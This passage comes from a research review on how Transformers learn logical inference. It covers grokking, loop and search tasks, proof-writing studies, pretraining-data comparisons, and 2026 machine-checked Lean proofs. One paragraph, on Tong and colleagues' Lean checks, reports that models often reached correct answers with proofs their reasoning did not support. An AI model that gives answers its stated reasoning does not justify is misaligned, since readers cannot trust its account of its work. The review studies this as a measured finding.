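A further experiment fits their reading. They fine-tuned a small Llama model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 translation problems and 100,000 countermodel problems. Its translation score rose by 84 points and its countermodel score by 25.6, but its validity score fell by 5.7. If the model had judged validity by translating sentences and searching for countermodels, getting better at both should have raised its validity score. But such narrow training can also damage other abilities, and a larger model might have applied the new skills to judging validity.

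The exception is Qwen3-32B, which did well on everything. Alibaba trained it extensively on reasoning, and its written reasoning was on average 7.5 times as long as that of the other models. Size alone evidently doesn't produce the skill, since Qwen2.5-Math has more than twice as many weights and got only 15% of the countermodels right.

### Random characters instead of words

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) reused SimpleLogic, the "if … then" problems on which BERT had failed when the sampling changed. One test set used ordinary adjectives and another replaced them with random strings, so "Batman is kind" might become "Batman is a#d}". Problems needed up to eleven reasoning steps. The table shows accuracy without worked examples, except for BERT, which Roy and colleagues fine-tuned on problems with up to seven steps.

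| Model | Ordinary words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65 | 61 |
| BERT Base, fine-tuned | 71 | 61 |

GPT-5 solved every problem in both sets, including the deepest. Of the models in these tests, it most clearly stayed accurate without relying on familiar words or short proofs. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 28 points when odd strings replaced the words. The drop may reflect trouble telling the strings apart more than trouble with inference, since pronounceable nonsense words did not lower the accuracy of the models in *LogicSkills*. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-1.7B all had reasoning training but got very different results, so such training does not guarantee success.

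### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest evidence now comes from mathematics. Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs mechanically, accepting a step only if it follows by fixed rules, whatever the symbols stand for. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, however trivial, while proofs for human readers skip the obvious ones. Writing a Lean proof therefore requires logical inference in the strict sense, and such proofs can be far longer than those in any benchmark.

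Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians had published a proof of the theorem decades earlier, but nobody had formalized the whole argument.

That objection doesn't apply to VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products, each taking one number from every row and column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products, and a computer can find it with relatively few additions and multiplications. Valiant's conjecture is that the permanent can't be computed with so few.

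Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that by Anthropic's proof the number of operations needed for an n × n grid is at least

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0

Any polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n for every k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof gives the same formula with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs have Lean versions. Anthropic's has roughly 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had announced that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*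 (Aaronson, 2026).

These proofs show that systems built on Transformers can produce long valid inferences, including on problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The models could not have memorized the proofs, because nobody had found them before.

### Why the proofs don't credit pretraining alone

The models behind these proofs differ from a merely pretrained network in at least three ways, and each could explain the result.

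Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. This suits logic and mathematics well because a program can often check the answer. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and in the experiments with small models, predicting formulas taught AND and OR only under favourable conditions. Reinforcement learning can reward correct inference directly, so a model could have acquired much of its logical ability at this stage.

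The models that stand out in the tests above, o1, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, were all trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. But they also differ from the other models in size, pretraining text and many other respects, so the pattern only suggests that this training helps. The closest thing to a controlled comparison, PaLM 2 against Flan-PaLM 2, tests the effect of training a model to follow instructions, not the effect of this reinforcement learning.

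These models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives a Transformer more computational power, however it was trained. Qwen3-32B's lead may therefore come partly from its long answers, and most of the models Wang and Shi tested had no chance to write out their reasoning.

Finally, a proof assistant can catch mistakes while the system works. Suppose 5.9% of a model's steps were invalid, as with text-davinci-002, and the errors were independent. The model would complete a 100-step proof without an error about 0.2% of the time. If a checker rejected each bad step and let the model try again, the model would need only about 106 attempted steps to finish. So a long, correct proof does not imply that the model alone is reliable at each step. Aaronson notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one have been withdrawn.

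However, Lean accepts valid steps that don't help complete the proof, and choosing such steps was the error that made text-davinci-002 fail. Finding a proof of VP ≠ VNP would take a great deal of planning, and that ability has to come from the model's training, a large search, or both.

Pretraining is still needed because a network with random weights would write random symbols and almost never solve a problem, leaving reinforcement learning almost nothing to reward. Pretraining may matter mainly because it enables a model to solve some problems. To measure how much it contributes to inference itself, researchers can keep the later training fixed and change the pretraining, as they do when they vary the pretraining corpus.

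## 2024 to 2026: Proof steps and long training in models trained from scratch

Researchers can also measure what pretraining on text contributes by leaving it out and improving the training on the task itself. They have trained Transformers from random weights to write out proofs, kept training them long after they fit their data, and designed training problems that cannot be solved by shortcuts.

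### Writing proofs about family relations

In an early attempt, *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) trained small Transformers, with about 3 million weights, on stories about families. In one story, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and the model has to say how Florence is related to Betty. The proof has two steps. Gregorio is the brother of Betty's granddaughter, so he is Betty's grandson, and Florence is his sister, so she is Betty's granddaughter.

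The training set had 300,000 stories that stated two, four or six relations, and the test stories stated two to ten. Some models learned to write the proof before the answer, while others learned to answer directly. When the stories were built from fixed template sentences, most models did well on new stories with up to six relations, including those with three or five, which training had left out. All the models had trouble with seven or more. A network with 145 million weights did little better than the small one.

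The models that answered directly tended to do better than those that wrote proofs, partly because the written proofs were often invalid at lengths missing from the training data, even at three and five relations. To see whether a correct proof would help, Gontier and colleagues put the true proof in the input. This raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the stories grew longer, even though the model only had to copy the answer from the proof. They suspected that the models had learned to look for the answer at a particular position, which shifts in longer stories.

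The effect of proof order fits this suspicion. Models answered more accurately when their proofs began with the final conclusion and worked backwards than when their proofs ended with it, even though they wrote fewer of the backward proofs correctly. In a backward proof, the answer always comes right after the story, however long the proof is.

### Training long after the data fit

A network can also learn to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a task they call composition. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model has to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Most logic tests include the premises in the question, but here the model has to store them in its weights during training.

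Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts about each, 40,000 facts in all. They trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on all the facts and on a sample of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them. The sample excluded every conclusion from a chosen 5% of the facts. The in-distribution test used unseen conclusions from the other 95%, and the out-of-distribution test used conclusions from that 5%.

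The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on the in-distribution test had never exceeded 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on that test. This delayed generalization, called grokking, also occurred in the experiments on English questions. On the out-of-distribution test, the model still got nothing right after 2 million steps.

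To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced individual vectors inside the network with vectors from a run on a different question and checked whether the answer changed. At first, the network mostly memorised each conclusion separately. After grokking, its lower layers looked up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle) and its upper layers looked up the second (Michelle's year of birth). Wang and colleagues call this pathway the generalising circuit.

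The proposed explanation for the switch is that the circuit stores less than memorisation does. With 7.2 training conclusions per single fact, memorising takes about 314,000 entries (40,000 facts and 273,600 conclusions). The circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts, one for each lookup, or 80,000 entries. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, so over long training it favours the solution that stores less. If this is right, more conclusions per fact should speed up the switch, and they did. With 18 per fact, test accuracy reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the dataset while keeping the ratio fixed did not speed up generalisation relative to fitting the training data.

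The circuit also explains the out-of-distribution failure. The upper layers store only facts that served as the second premise of some training conclusion, and the facts set aside were never used that way. If "Michelle was born in 1964" had been set aside, the network would have stored it only in the lower layers, where the second lookup could not use it.

In their other task, comparison, the model learns facts such as people's ages and has to say which of two people is younger. The generalising circuit looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, the model also answered correctly about people whose ages it had never seen compared in training. A variant of the Universal Transformer, in which layers share weights, improved out-of-distribution composition, as one would expect if the difficulty is where the network stores its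 facts.

Wang and colleagues also made a harder comparison task, in which the model has to find two linking entities among thousands of facts. A Transformer trained from scratch got 99.3% right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, large pretrained models of the time, got at most 37.3%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The test favored the small model, which had trained on these facts for a long time, while the large models had to read them from the prompt. Still, the result shows that a network can learn a difficult inference without any text corpus if it trains long enough on one fixed set of facts.

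### Chains of meaningless letters

Long training has had mixed results when the question includes the premises. *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models* (Pirozelli and Cozman, 2025) tested a single rule, modus ponens, which says that if p is true and p implies q, then q is true. Each problem consists of a starting letter, six shuffled implications and a final letter. One problem starts with c, gives the implications e→y, n→p, y→b, p→z, v→s and c→v, and ends with z. The answer is "true" because two implications in a row lead from the start (c→v→s) and two lead to the end (n→p→z). In a "false" problem, only one implication leads from the start and only one leads to the end.

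Pirozelli and Cozman trained BERT-style networks from random weights on 900,000 such problems. A network with a single layer needed 48 attention heads to exceed 99% accuracy, but over 97% of the runs with two to six layers succeeded with at most six heads. Accuracy usually jumped after a long period of slow progress, a pattern they also identify as grokking.

They then removed every problem containing the letter p from the training data and tested only on problems with p. The best networks reached up to 93% accuracy, and none solved the task. This score may overstate how well the networks apply the rule to a new letter, because the two ends of a problem always agree and a network could often answer from the end that doesn't involve p. On the other hand, training never adjusted the weights that represent p, so perfect accuracy is a lot to expect.

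When each chain needed three steps, the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did not generalise to new problems, even after up to 10,000 passes through the data. Pirozelli and Cozman think the networks learn which implications form a valid chain rather than applying the rule step by step. By their estimate, a network would have to learn at least 422,500 combinations for two steps and about 274 million for three. A training set of 900,000 problems could cover many of the two-step combinations but under 1% of the three-step ones.

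Their problems also test something narrower than entailment. The chain from the first letter to the last is always broken, so the last letter never follows from the first, and the network only has to work out how far the chain reaches from each end.

### When no part of the problem gives a clue

Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which should slightly improve the answers. If a few input tokens give a hint about the answer, training can start from that hint and improve. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* that Transformers trained from scratch fail on problems without such hints.

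The researchers' main example is composing syllogisms, which here means chaining implications. If task 4 has priority over task 1, and task 1 has priority over tasks 2, 3 and 5, then task 4 has priority over task 2, but the order of tasks 3 and 5 is unknown. When the researchers drew 24 implications at random, a Transformer soon got more than 80% of the questions right. Further tests suggested that it was using shortcuts, such as counting how many implications mention a statement, so they designed problems in which the implications form either one loop or two. The table shows a small version with six statements, where the question is whether a implies d.

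| Version | Implications, listed in random order | Does a imply d? |
|---|---|---|
| One loop | a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e, e→f, f→a | yes |
| Two loops | a→b, b→c, c→a, d→e, e→f, f→d | no |

Counting letters does not distinguish the two versions, because each letter occurs twice in both. Looking at any two implications does not either, because pairs such as a→b and b→c are equally likely in both. Distinguishing them takes at least three implications, which can show, for instance, that c leads back to a. When the two loops have n statements each, it takes at least n implications.

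The globality degree measures this. Let X be the input, with N tokens, and Y the correct answer. The degree is the smallest number k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X_S, token counts; Y) ≥ 1/Nᶜ, for some constant c

Here X_S denotes the tokens at those positions, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing does not help predict another. The degree is thus the number of tokens a network must consider together, in addition to knowing how often each token occurs, to do noticeably better than guessing. For the loops, it is at least n.

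Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a Transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the degree stays constant as problems grow. They proved the "only if" part for one variant of the loop task, under technical assumptions about the network and its training. In their experiments, the amount of training needed rose steeply with n. A network with 10 million weights failed to learn loops of seven or more statements in 100,000 training steps, each on 512 new problems.

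### Steps that depend only on the last one

Showing the model which steps to write during training removes the obstacle. In the example with two loops, the model can start at a, follow the arrows and write "a, b, c, a", which shows that it has returned to a without reaching d. It only has to find one implication to write each letter. The globality degree of each step is at most three, however long the loop, and Transformers learned this version easily. Abbe and colleagues proved, for the same variant and under similar assumptions, that training still fails if the model has room for steps but isn't shown what to write.

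Correct steps during training did not guarantee length generalisation, though. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on graphs of 24 statements with a six-step path, then tested it on graphs of the same size with twelve-step paths. It was perfect on the training distribution but failed on the longer paths.

To fix this, they used what they call an inductive scratchpad, in which each step depends only on the question Q and the step before it:

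s[i+1] = g(Q, s[i])

They enforced this by hiding all earlier steps from the model and renumbering the positions, so that the twelfth step looks like the second. The network only has to learn the rule for going from one step to the next. The model trained on six-step paths could then also solve twelve-step paths. With the same method, a model trained to tell whether up to 30 bits contain an odd number of ones generalised to 50 or 55 bits, and a model trained to add numbers of up to four digits could add 26-digit numbers when the input was written in an unusual format.

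Renumbering also deals with a problem that Gontier and colleagues suspected, that a model learns where to look instead of what to look for. But researchers have to know a suitable series of steps in advance, and each step must contain everything the next one needs. That is simple when only one step is possible at each point, but in most proofs several rules apply at any point and the model has to choose one.

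### Learning which step to take

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied the choice between valid proof steps in its simplest form. In one example, Alice is a mammal and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. The rules state that mammals have fur, that anything with fur sheds, that mammals are warm-blooded, and that warm-blooded animals can shiver. The model has to name the next step of the proof, which is that Alice is warm-blooded. "Alice has fur" also follows from the rules, but it doesn't help prove the goal. GPT-3's text-davinci-002 had often failed by taking valid but useless steps like this.

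The lookahead is the number of steps a model must look ahead to find the right branch. In this example it is two. Large lookaheads are extremely rare in randomly drawn problems, so the researchers designed a balanced distribution in which every lookahead is equally common and simple shortcuts do not work. They trained small six-layer Transformers from scratch on 883 million problems with up to 41 statements each.

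The model trained on ordinary random problems did badly on larger lookaheads. The model trained on balanced problems was nearly perfect on new balanced problems, ordinary random problems and problems in which several chains fan out from the start. This tiny network, with no pretraining, passed the kind of test that BERT had failed on SimpleLogic when the sampling method changed, though the rules here were simpler, with only one condition each.

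The researchers worked out how the network searches by tracing which attention weights affected the answer. For every statement, the network keeps a set of the statements reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so if b is in a's set, the network can add everything in b's set to a's. Sets can double in size with each layer, so six layers could in principle cover a chain of 64 statements. The network did not always merge the largest sets available, because the training problems did not require it. This probably explains why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

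This success seems to conflict with the results of Abbe and colleagues, whose much larger networks could not learn loops of seven statements. The results probably differ because many of the balanced problems have a short lookahead, so a few tokens are enough to find the answer. A network can learn these first and then extend the method. In the loop task, all the problems in a training run are equally long, so there are no easier ones to start from.

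With eight layers and 236 million training problems, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the number of statements in each problem rose. Larger networks did not learn more reliably. Models trained to write out their search step by step needed only three or four layers, but they also had more difficulty with larger problems.

Saparov and colleagues concluded that larger Transformers will not learn to search robustly with standard training, but they tested only tiny networks and acknowledged that much larger ones might behave differently. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 don't show whether the conclusion is right, because the systems that produced them had much more than standard training.

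### Proofs for 23 million statements

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) is a much larger study of when written proofs help. Its dataset has over 23 million generated statements of propositional logic, with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. A model has to decide whether a statement is true or false. For a false statement, the "proof" is a search that tries each possibility, backtracks when it gets stuck and finds no proof.

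In their main experiment, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models (Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) rather than training models from scratch. One group learned to answer directly, and another learned to write the proof first. Both groups were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

There are four kinds of statement. Two are broad, with many different statements of each size. One of these allows "and", "or" and "if … then", and the other allows only "if … then". The remaining two kinds are narrow. One is about whether a letter appears in a list, as in "if p, then q or r or p". The other uses the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. Proofs of these pigeonhole statements can be extremely long.

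The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights, except on the pigeonhole statements, where the model has 7 billion. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. Some of these figures are ranges because the records don't show which statements the model left unanswered.

| Kind of statement | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, proof first | Balanced, answer only | Balanced, proof first |
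|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three connectives | 78.6 | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.9–88.9 |
| Only "if … then" | 34.8 | 76.4 | 59.1 | 66.6–69.6 |
| Letter in a list | 100.0 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 96.2–97.1 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 90.5 | 33.8–59.4 |

Writing the proof helped on the broad kinds of statements and hurt on the narrow ones. The balanced figures are more informative, especially for "if … then" statements, because 99% of those in training were true but only about 14% of the longer ones in the test were. A model that always answered "false" would have scored about 86% on them, higher than either model. On the pigeonhole statements, the model that wrote proofs gave no answer about half the time, mostly because it reached its length limit before finishing.

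The benefit came from writing out the proof steps during the test; training on proofs was not enough. Tong and colleagues took models that had learned to write proofs and trained one copy of each to answer immediately, without writing a proof. On statements with all three connectives, these copies scored a median of 69%, compared with 82% for copies that kept writing proofs.

However, a correct answer often came with a faulty proof. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check 100 outputs of each kind from a 7-billion-weight model. On "if … then" statements, the model gave the right answer 59 times, but only 23 of those outputs were correct throughout. It called 37 statements true but gave a valid proof of only one of them. These pretrained models had also learned to give answers that their written reasoning did not support.

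The study starts from random weights only in a much simpler task, using a one-layer Transformer. Symbols form several parallel chains, and the network has to decide whether two symbols belong to the same chain. It trains on pairs that are close together and is tested on pairs farther apart. One version answers immediately, while the other first lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain. As Tong and colleagues added more chains, the accuracy of the version that answered immediately fell roughly in proportion to one over the square of the number of chains, while the version that wrote the list stayed accurate.

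The written version generalises well partly because of the task's design. The network has no position signals, so it treats the listed symbols as an unordered collection, which is nearly the same whether the two symbols are close or far apart. But a longer list makes the one symbol that matters harder to detect. A network four times as wide can handle chains about four times as long if it answers at once, but only about twice as long if it writes the list. The task also leaves out pairs in reverse order, so it does not test whether the network can distinguish "p implies q" from "q implies p".

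### Is a large corpus necessary?

Transformers can learn to chain simple rules without pretraining. The search networks of Saparov and colleagues started from random weights and trained on hundreds of millions of problems from a carefully designed distribution, with no ordinary text. They stayed accurate when the problems were sampled differently. Wang and colleagues' models needed a great deal of training and the right mix of facts and conclusions, and those of Abbe and colleagues needed someone to write out the right steps. Nearly all of this evidence concerns chains of single implications or lookups, with no "or" and no "not", so it does not show that the same methods would work on the 2018 entailment problems.

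Pretraining could still help with problems that a model cannot learn from random weights. The proof by Abbe and colleagues assumes random initial weights, so it does not apply to a pretrained network. They suggest that a model pretrained on tasks with inductive steps might use such steps on new tasks, but left this for later work. The pigeonhole results show that pretraining on a large corpus does not by itself solve the length problem, since the models that wrote proofs mostly failed on the pigeonhole problems.

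Gontier and colleagues trained GPT-2, with about 125 million weights, on the family stories, once from random weights and once from its pretrained weights. The pretrained version generally did better. The gain was negligible when the model had to write short forward proofs, and larger when it wrote them backwards or answered without writing a proof.

This comparison used stories that crowdworkers had written in everyday English, such as one in which Gregorio takes his sister Florence to a baseball game. The small models trained from scratch had done well on template versions of these stories, up to the length they had trained on, but badly on the crowdworkers' versions. Both versions use the same family relations and the same rules for combining them, so the small models failed because they couldn't read the crowdworkers' English. Pretraining on English would help with that, so the gain it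 gave GPT-2 may have had little to do with inference.

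## 2024 to 2026: Which pretraining data improves logical inference

Gontier and colleagues compared random and pretrained weights, so they could see whether a corpus helped but not what in it helped. To find that out, researchers can train the same network on different data and test each version on the same logic problems. A network might learn English syntax, the right answer format, reusable procedures, or rules of inference from its data. A logic test score usually reflects a mix of these effects, and only some experiments can separate them.

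### Reading the problem

In *LOGICINFERENCE*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2022) directly compared models trained from scratch with pretrained models on formal logic. They generated about 119,000 training problems in propositional logic and a small part of first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". Some problems require translating English into formulas. Others require finding what follows from the premises in one step, or writing a chain of steps that proves or refutes a statement. They trained three sizes of Google's T5, each once from random weights and once from its pretrained weights, and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol matched.

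| Test | Starting weights | 77 million weights | 248 million | 783 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | random | 89.0 | 87.2 | 79.3 |
| New problems | pretrained | 85.3 | 82.1 | 88.6 |
| New combinations of rules | random | 78.8 | 75.0 | 64.0 |
| New combinations of rules | pretrained | 77.4 | 76.3 | 78.9 |
| More premises than in training | random | 33.5 | 25.7 | 18.7 |
| More premises than in training | pretrained | 38.4 | 37.0 | 45.9 |

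On the first two tests, the best model trained from scratch did as well as the best pretrained one. Pretraining clearly helped only with longer problems, and even there the best model got fewer than half right. Pretraining also helped the largest model on every test, possibly because that model overfitted when trained from scratch.

Pretraining helped on longer problems partly by making the models better at translating longer English arguments into formulas, a particular weakness of the models trained from scratch. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa did worse when random words replaced the English ones. The comparison between the pretrained and from-scratch models is fairly well controlled, since they had the same architecture and training problems. The models trained from scratch got 50,000 training steps and the pretrained ones 20,000, so extra fine-tuning can't explain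 the pretrained models' lead on long problems.

### Answering in the right format

Many researchers have suspected that code teaches models to reason, because programs are precise and contain many conditions. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage ...*, tested this by training GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 200 million tokens from a single source, which was one of ten programming languages, Wikipedia or one of two collections of web text.

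The researchers then showed each model three solved examples and a new problem, with no further training. Their main test, FLD, consists of generated deduction problems about meaningless events, with statements such as "the Eurasian does not occur if the hospitableness happens". The model has to answer PROVED, DISPROVED or UNKNOWN. The other test, bAbI, has simpler questions with one-word answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the sources.

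| Pretraining data | FLD | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 35 | 3 |
| Python | 34 | 7 |
| HTML | 33 | 5 |
| Java | 5 | 4 |
| Wikipedia | 14 | 1 |
| Web text (FineWeb) | 0 | 0 |
| Web text (C4) | 0 | 0 |

Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that programming languages contain something that elicits logical inference, but note that the best FLD scores are close to chance, which is about a third with three possible answers. A model that always answered UNKNOWN would score far above zero, so the models trained on web text must have failed to give valid answers. In the published samples, the Python model wrote one of the three labels, while the FineWeb model wrote "CONTAIN" or kept repeating the prompt.

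Uchiyama and colleagues write that a model needs both the right format and the ability to reason, and that code provides both. The scores support only the claim about format, because HTML did as well as Python even though it mostly describes the layout of web pages and contains nothing resembling a deduction. Results were similar for models with up to 1.5 billion weights, which scored 32% after pretraining on Python and 0% after pretraining on web text.

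The researchers also altered the Python code to see which features mattered. Removing the comments lowered the FLD score from 34% to 23%. When they also shuffled the names of variables and functions, which breaks the connections between parts of a program, the score fell to zero. They take this as evidence that the model learns meaning from those connections. But the score also fell to zero when they replaced each name with its own random string, which removes the English words but keeps the connections. A score of zero again suggests that the answers were invalid, so this test doesn't show what the code taught the model about inference.

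The most informative result is in an appendix. Uchiyama and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one pretrained on Python and one on web text, on 10,000 FLD problems with written proofs. This gave both models the same practice with the format, and the order reversed. The web-text model got 50% right and the Python model 34%, and on problems with one-step proofs they got 77% and 53%. FLD problems are in English, and the web-text model was pretrained on far more English. The researchers trained only one model per dataset, so small differences mean little, but the gap on one-step proofs is large.

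Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran a much larger comparison of code and text. They trained models with 374 million weights on at least 132 billion tokens and repeated each run with five random seeds. In one design they kept the total amount of data fixed and raised the share of code from 0% to 90%. Because this also reduced the amount of English, in another design they kept the English fixed and added code until it made up half of the total. They compared those models with others given the same amount of extra plain text instead of code.

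More code in the pretraining data made models better at arithmetic and at translating English into a formal representation, such as eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake) for "a hedgehog ate the cake". It could also harm performance on tasks that depend on syntax, word forms or facts about the world. An earlier study, *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021), had found that a model pretrained mostly on code did about as well on two translation tasks of this kind as models pretrained on ordinary language. But Rabern and colleagues' tests showed that translating well into formal notation does not guarantee other logical skills.

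More code in the pretraining data may not improve everyday inference. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that among models with a billion weights, accuracy on two everyday inference datasets fell as the share of code rose (correlations of −0.68 and −0.53), while accuracy on a third rose slightly (0.25). These correlations come from only three shares of code, and the study warns that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

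### Procedures that apply to many problems

Researchers can also start from a finished model and estimate which documents produced a particular answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two of Cohere's models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare. That is far too expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

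influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer being studied, and L(x, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document x. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which moving the weights would make the model predict x worse. H is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how strongly moving the weights in each direction would worsen predictions on the rest of the training data. −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if training had given x a little more emphasis. Multiplying this by ∇f shows whether that shift makes the answer more or less likely.

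H is too large to compute for billions of weights, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it and left out the attention weights. As a check, they removed the most influential examples from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

The researchers scored 5 million documents from the pretraining corpus by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning problems. The reasoning problems were simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. A lack of answers in the corpus doesn't fully explain the difference, because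 for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents that had little influence.

The influential documents often contained the method for solving a problem. For all 20 slope problems, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, as a formula or as code. Documents that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, which was much less true of factual questions. Questions that looked like the slope problems but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern, although the layout of the written steps accounted for some of the pattern.

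The top documents came disproportionately from code and from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which appeared ten times as often as in a random sample. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made correct answers less likely, so its effect is mixed. The sample covered only a small part of the corpus and may have missed a few very influential documents. The main limitation is that nobody trained a model without the top documents, so this is not a controlled comparison.

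If the estimates are right, models learn procedures from pretraining that they can apply to new numbers. They might learn a rule such as modus ponens from text in the same way, since it is also a procedure that works with any content. But Ruis and colleagues did not test formal logic, and they found little sign that documents influencing one kind of problem also influenced another.

### Pretraining on data without language

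If procedures are what matters, a model might learn them from data without any language. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, studied this by training very small Transformers on transitive inference, such as concluding from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. Each problem uses seven images in a new random order. The prompt gives the order of every neighbouring pair, and the network has to compare two of the images.

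A network trained only on questions about neighbouring images in an order learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. It made no transitive inferences about images further apart, although it did better than chance when a question involved an image at either end of the order. When training included distant pairs, the network did make transitive inferences.

Another network trained on linear regression instead of ordering problems. Each prompt used a new hidden matrix W and listed vectors x with their outputs y = Wx, and the network had to predict the output for a new x. When Geerts and colleagues gave this network the ordering problems, with no further training, it made the transitive inferences.

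This is probably because regression gives every item a score. With three items, the neighbouring pairs require score(A) − score(B) = 1 and score(B) − score(C) = 1. The smallest scores that fit are 1, 0 and −1, so score(A) − score(C) is 2, which ranks A above C by twice the margin between neighbours. Like people and animals, the network was more accurate on pairs further apart in the order.

The result is real and fairly well controlled, because the architecture stayed the same and only the training task changed. But regression replaced training on neighbours instead of preceding it, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining improves what a model learns later. The prompt also never states that the relation is transitive, so the conclusion doesn't follow logically. If A, B and C were football teams and "bigger than" meant "beat", the same network would output that A beat C, which may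 be false. Pretraining gave the network an inductive bias that suits orderings, and that bias matches valid inference only when the relation is an ordering.

Geerts and colleagues then asked seven large pretrained models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle. The number line worked better for every model except the smallest. The researchers suggest this is because pretraining included many ordering tasks, but the instruction to imagine a circle may have been misleading.

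Others have trained networks on data without language before ordinary pretraining. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained small networks on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or producing balanced brackets. After training on brackets, a network's accuracy at retrieving an item from a long list rose from 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the symbols in the training data, which destroyed the pattern. Different algorithms helped with different skills.

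In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, adding 0.1% to 0.3% of such data beat standard pretraining. A model trained on web text reached the same loss with 55% of the text. These controlled results, with repeated runs for the small networks, support the idea that data can supply reusable procedures. However, the task closest to logic in the small experiments was sorting ten numbers.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a Transformer with 254 million weights on logic before training it on ordinary text. A program generated derivations from 247 rule patterns in propositional, syllogistic and first-order logic. It worked backwards from a goal, so that "q or p" might become three premises, "if g then q", "if f then p" and "g or f". The Transformer learned to predict the next step of each derivation, for about 2.5 billion tokens. Cheng and colleagues then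 replaced the parts of the network that depend on the vocabulary and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

They compared this network with one that had no warm-up, one warmed up on algorithms, and one warmed up on bracket languages. The bracket languages came from an earlier study, *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), which aimed to give models a bias towards the nested structure of natural language. On the grammar test BLiMP, all four networks reached about 80% within 25 billion tokens and then stopped improving, with the bracket-trained network slightly ahead. Warming up on derivations therefore did little to improve the network's grammar.

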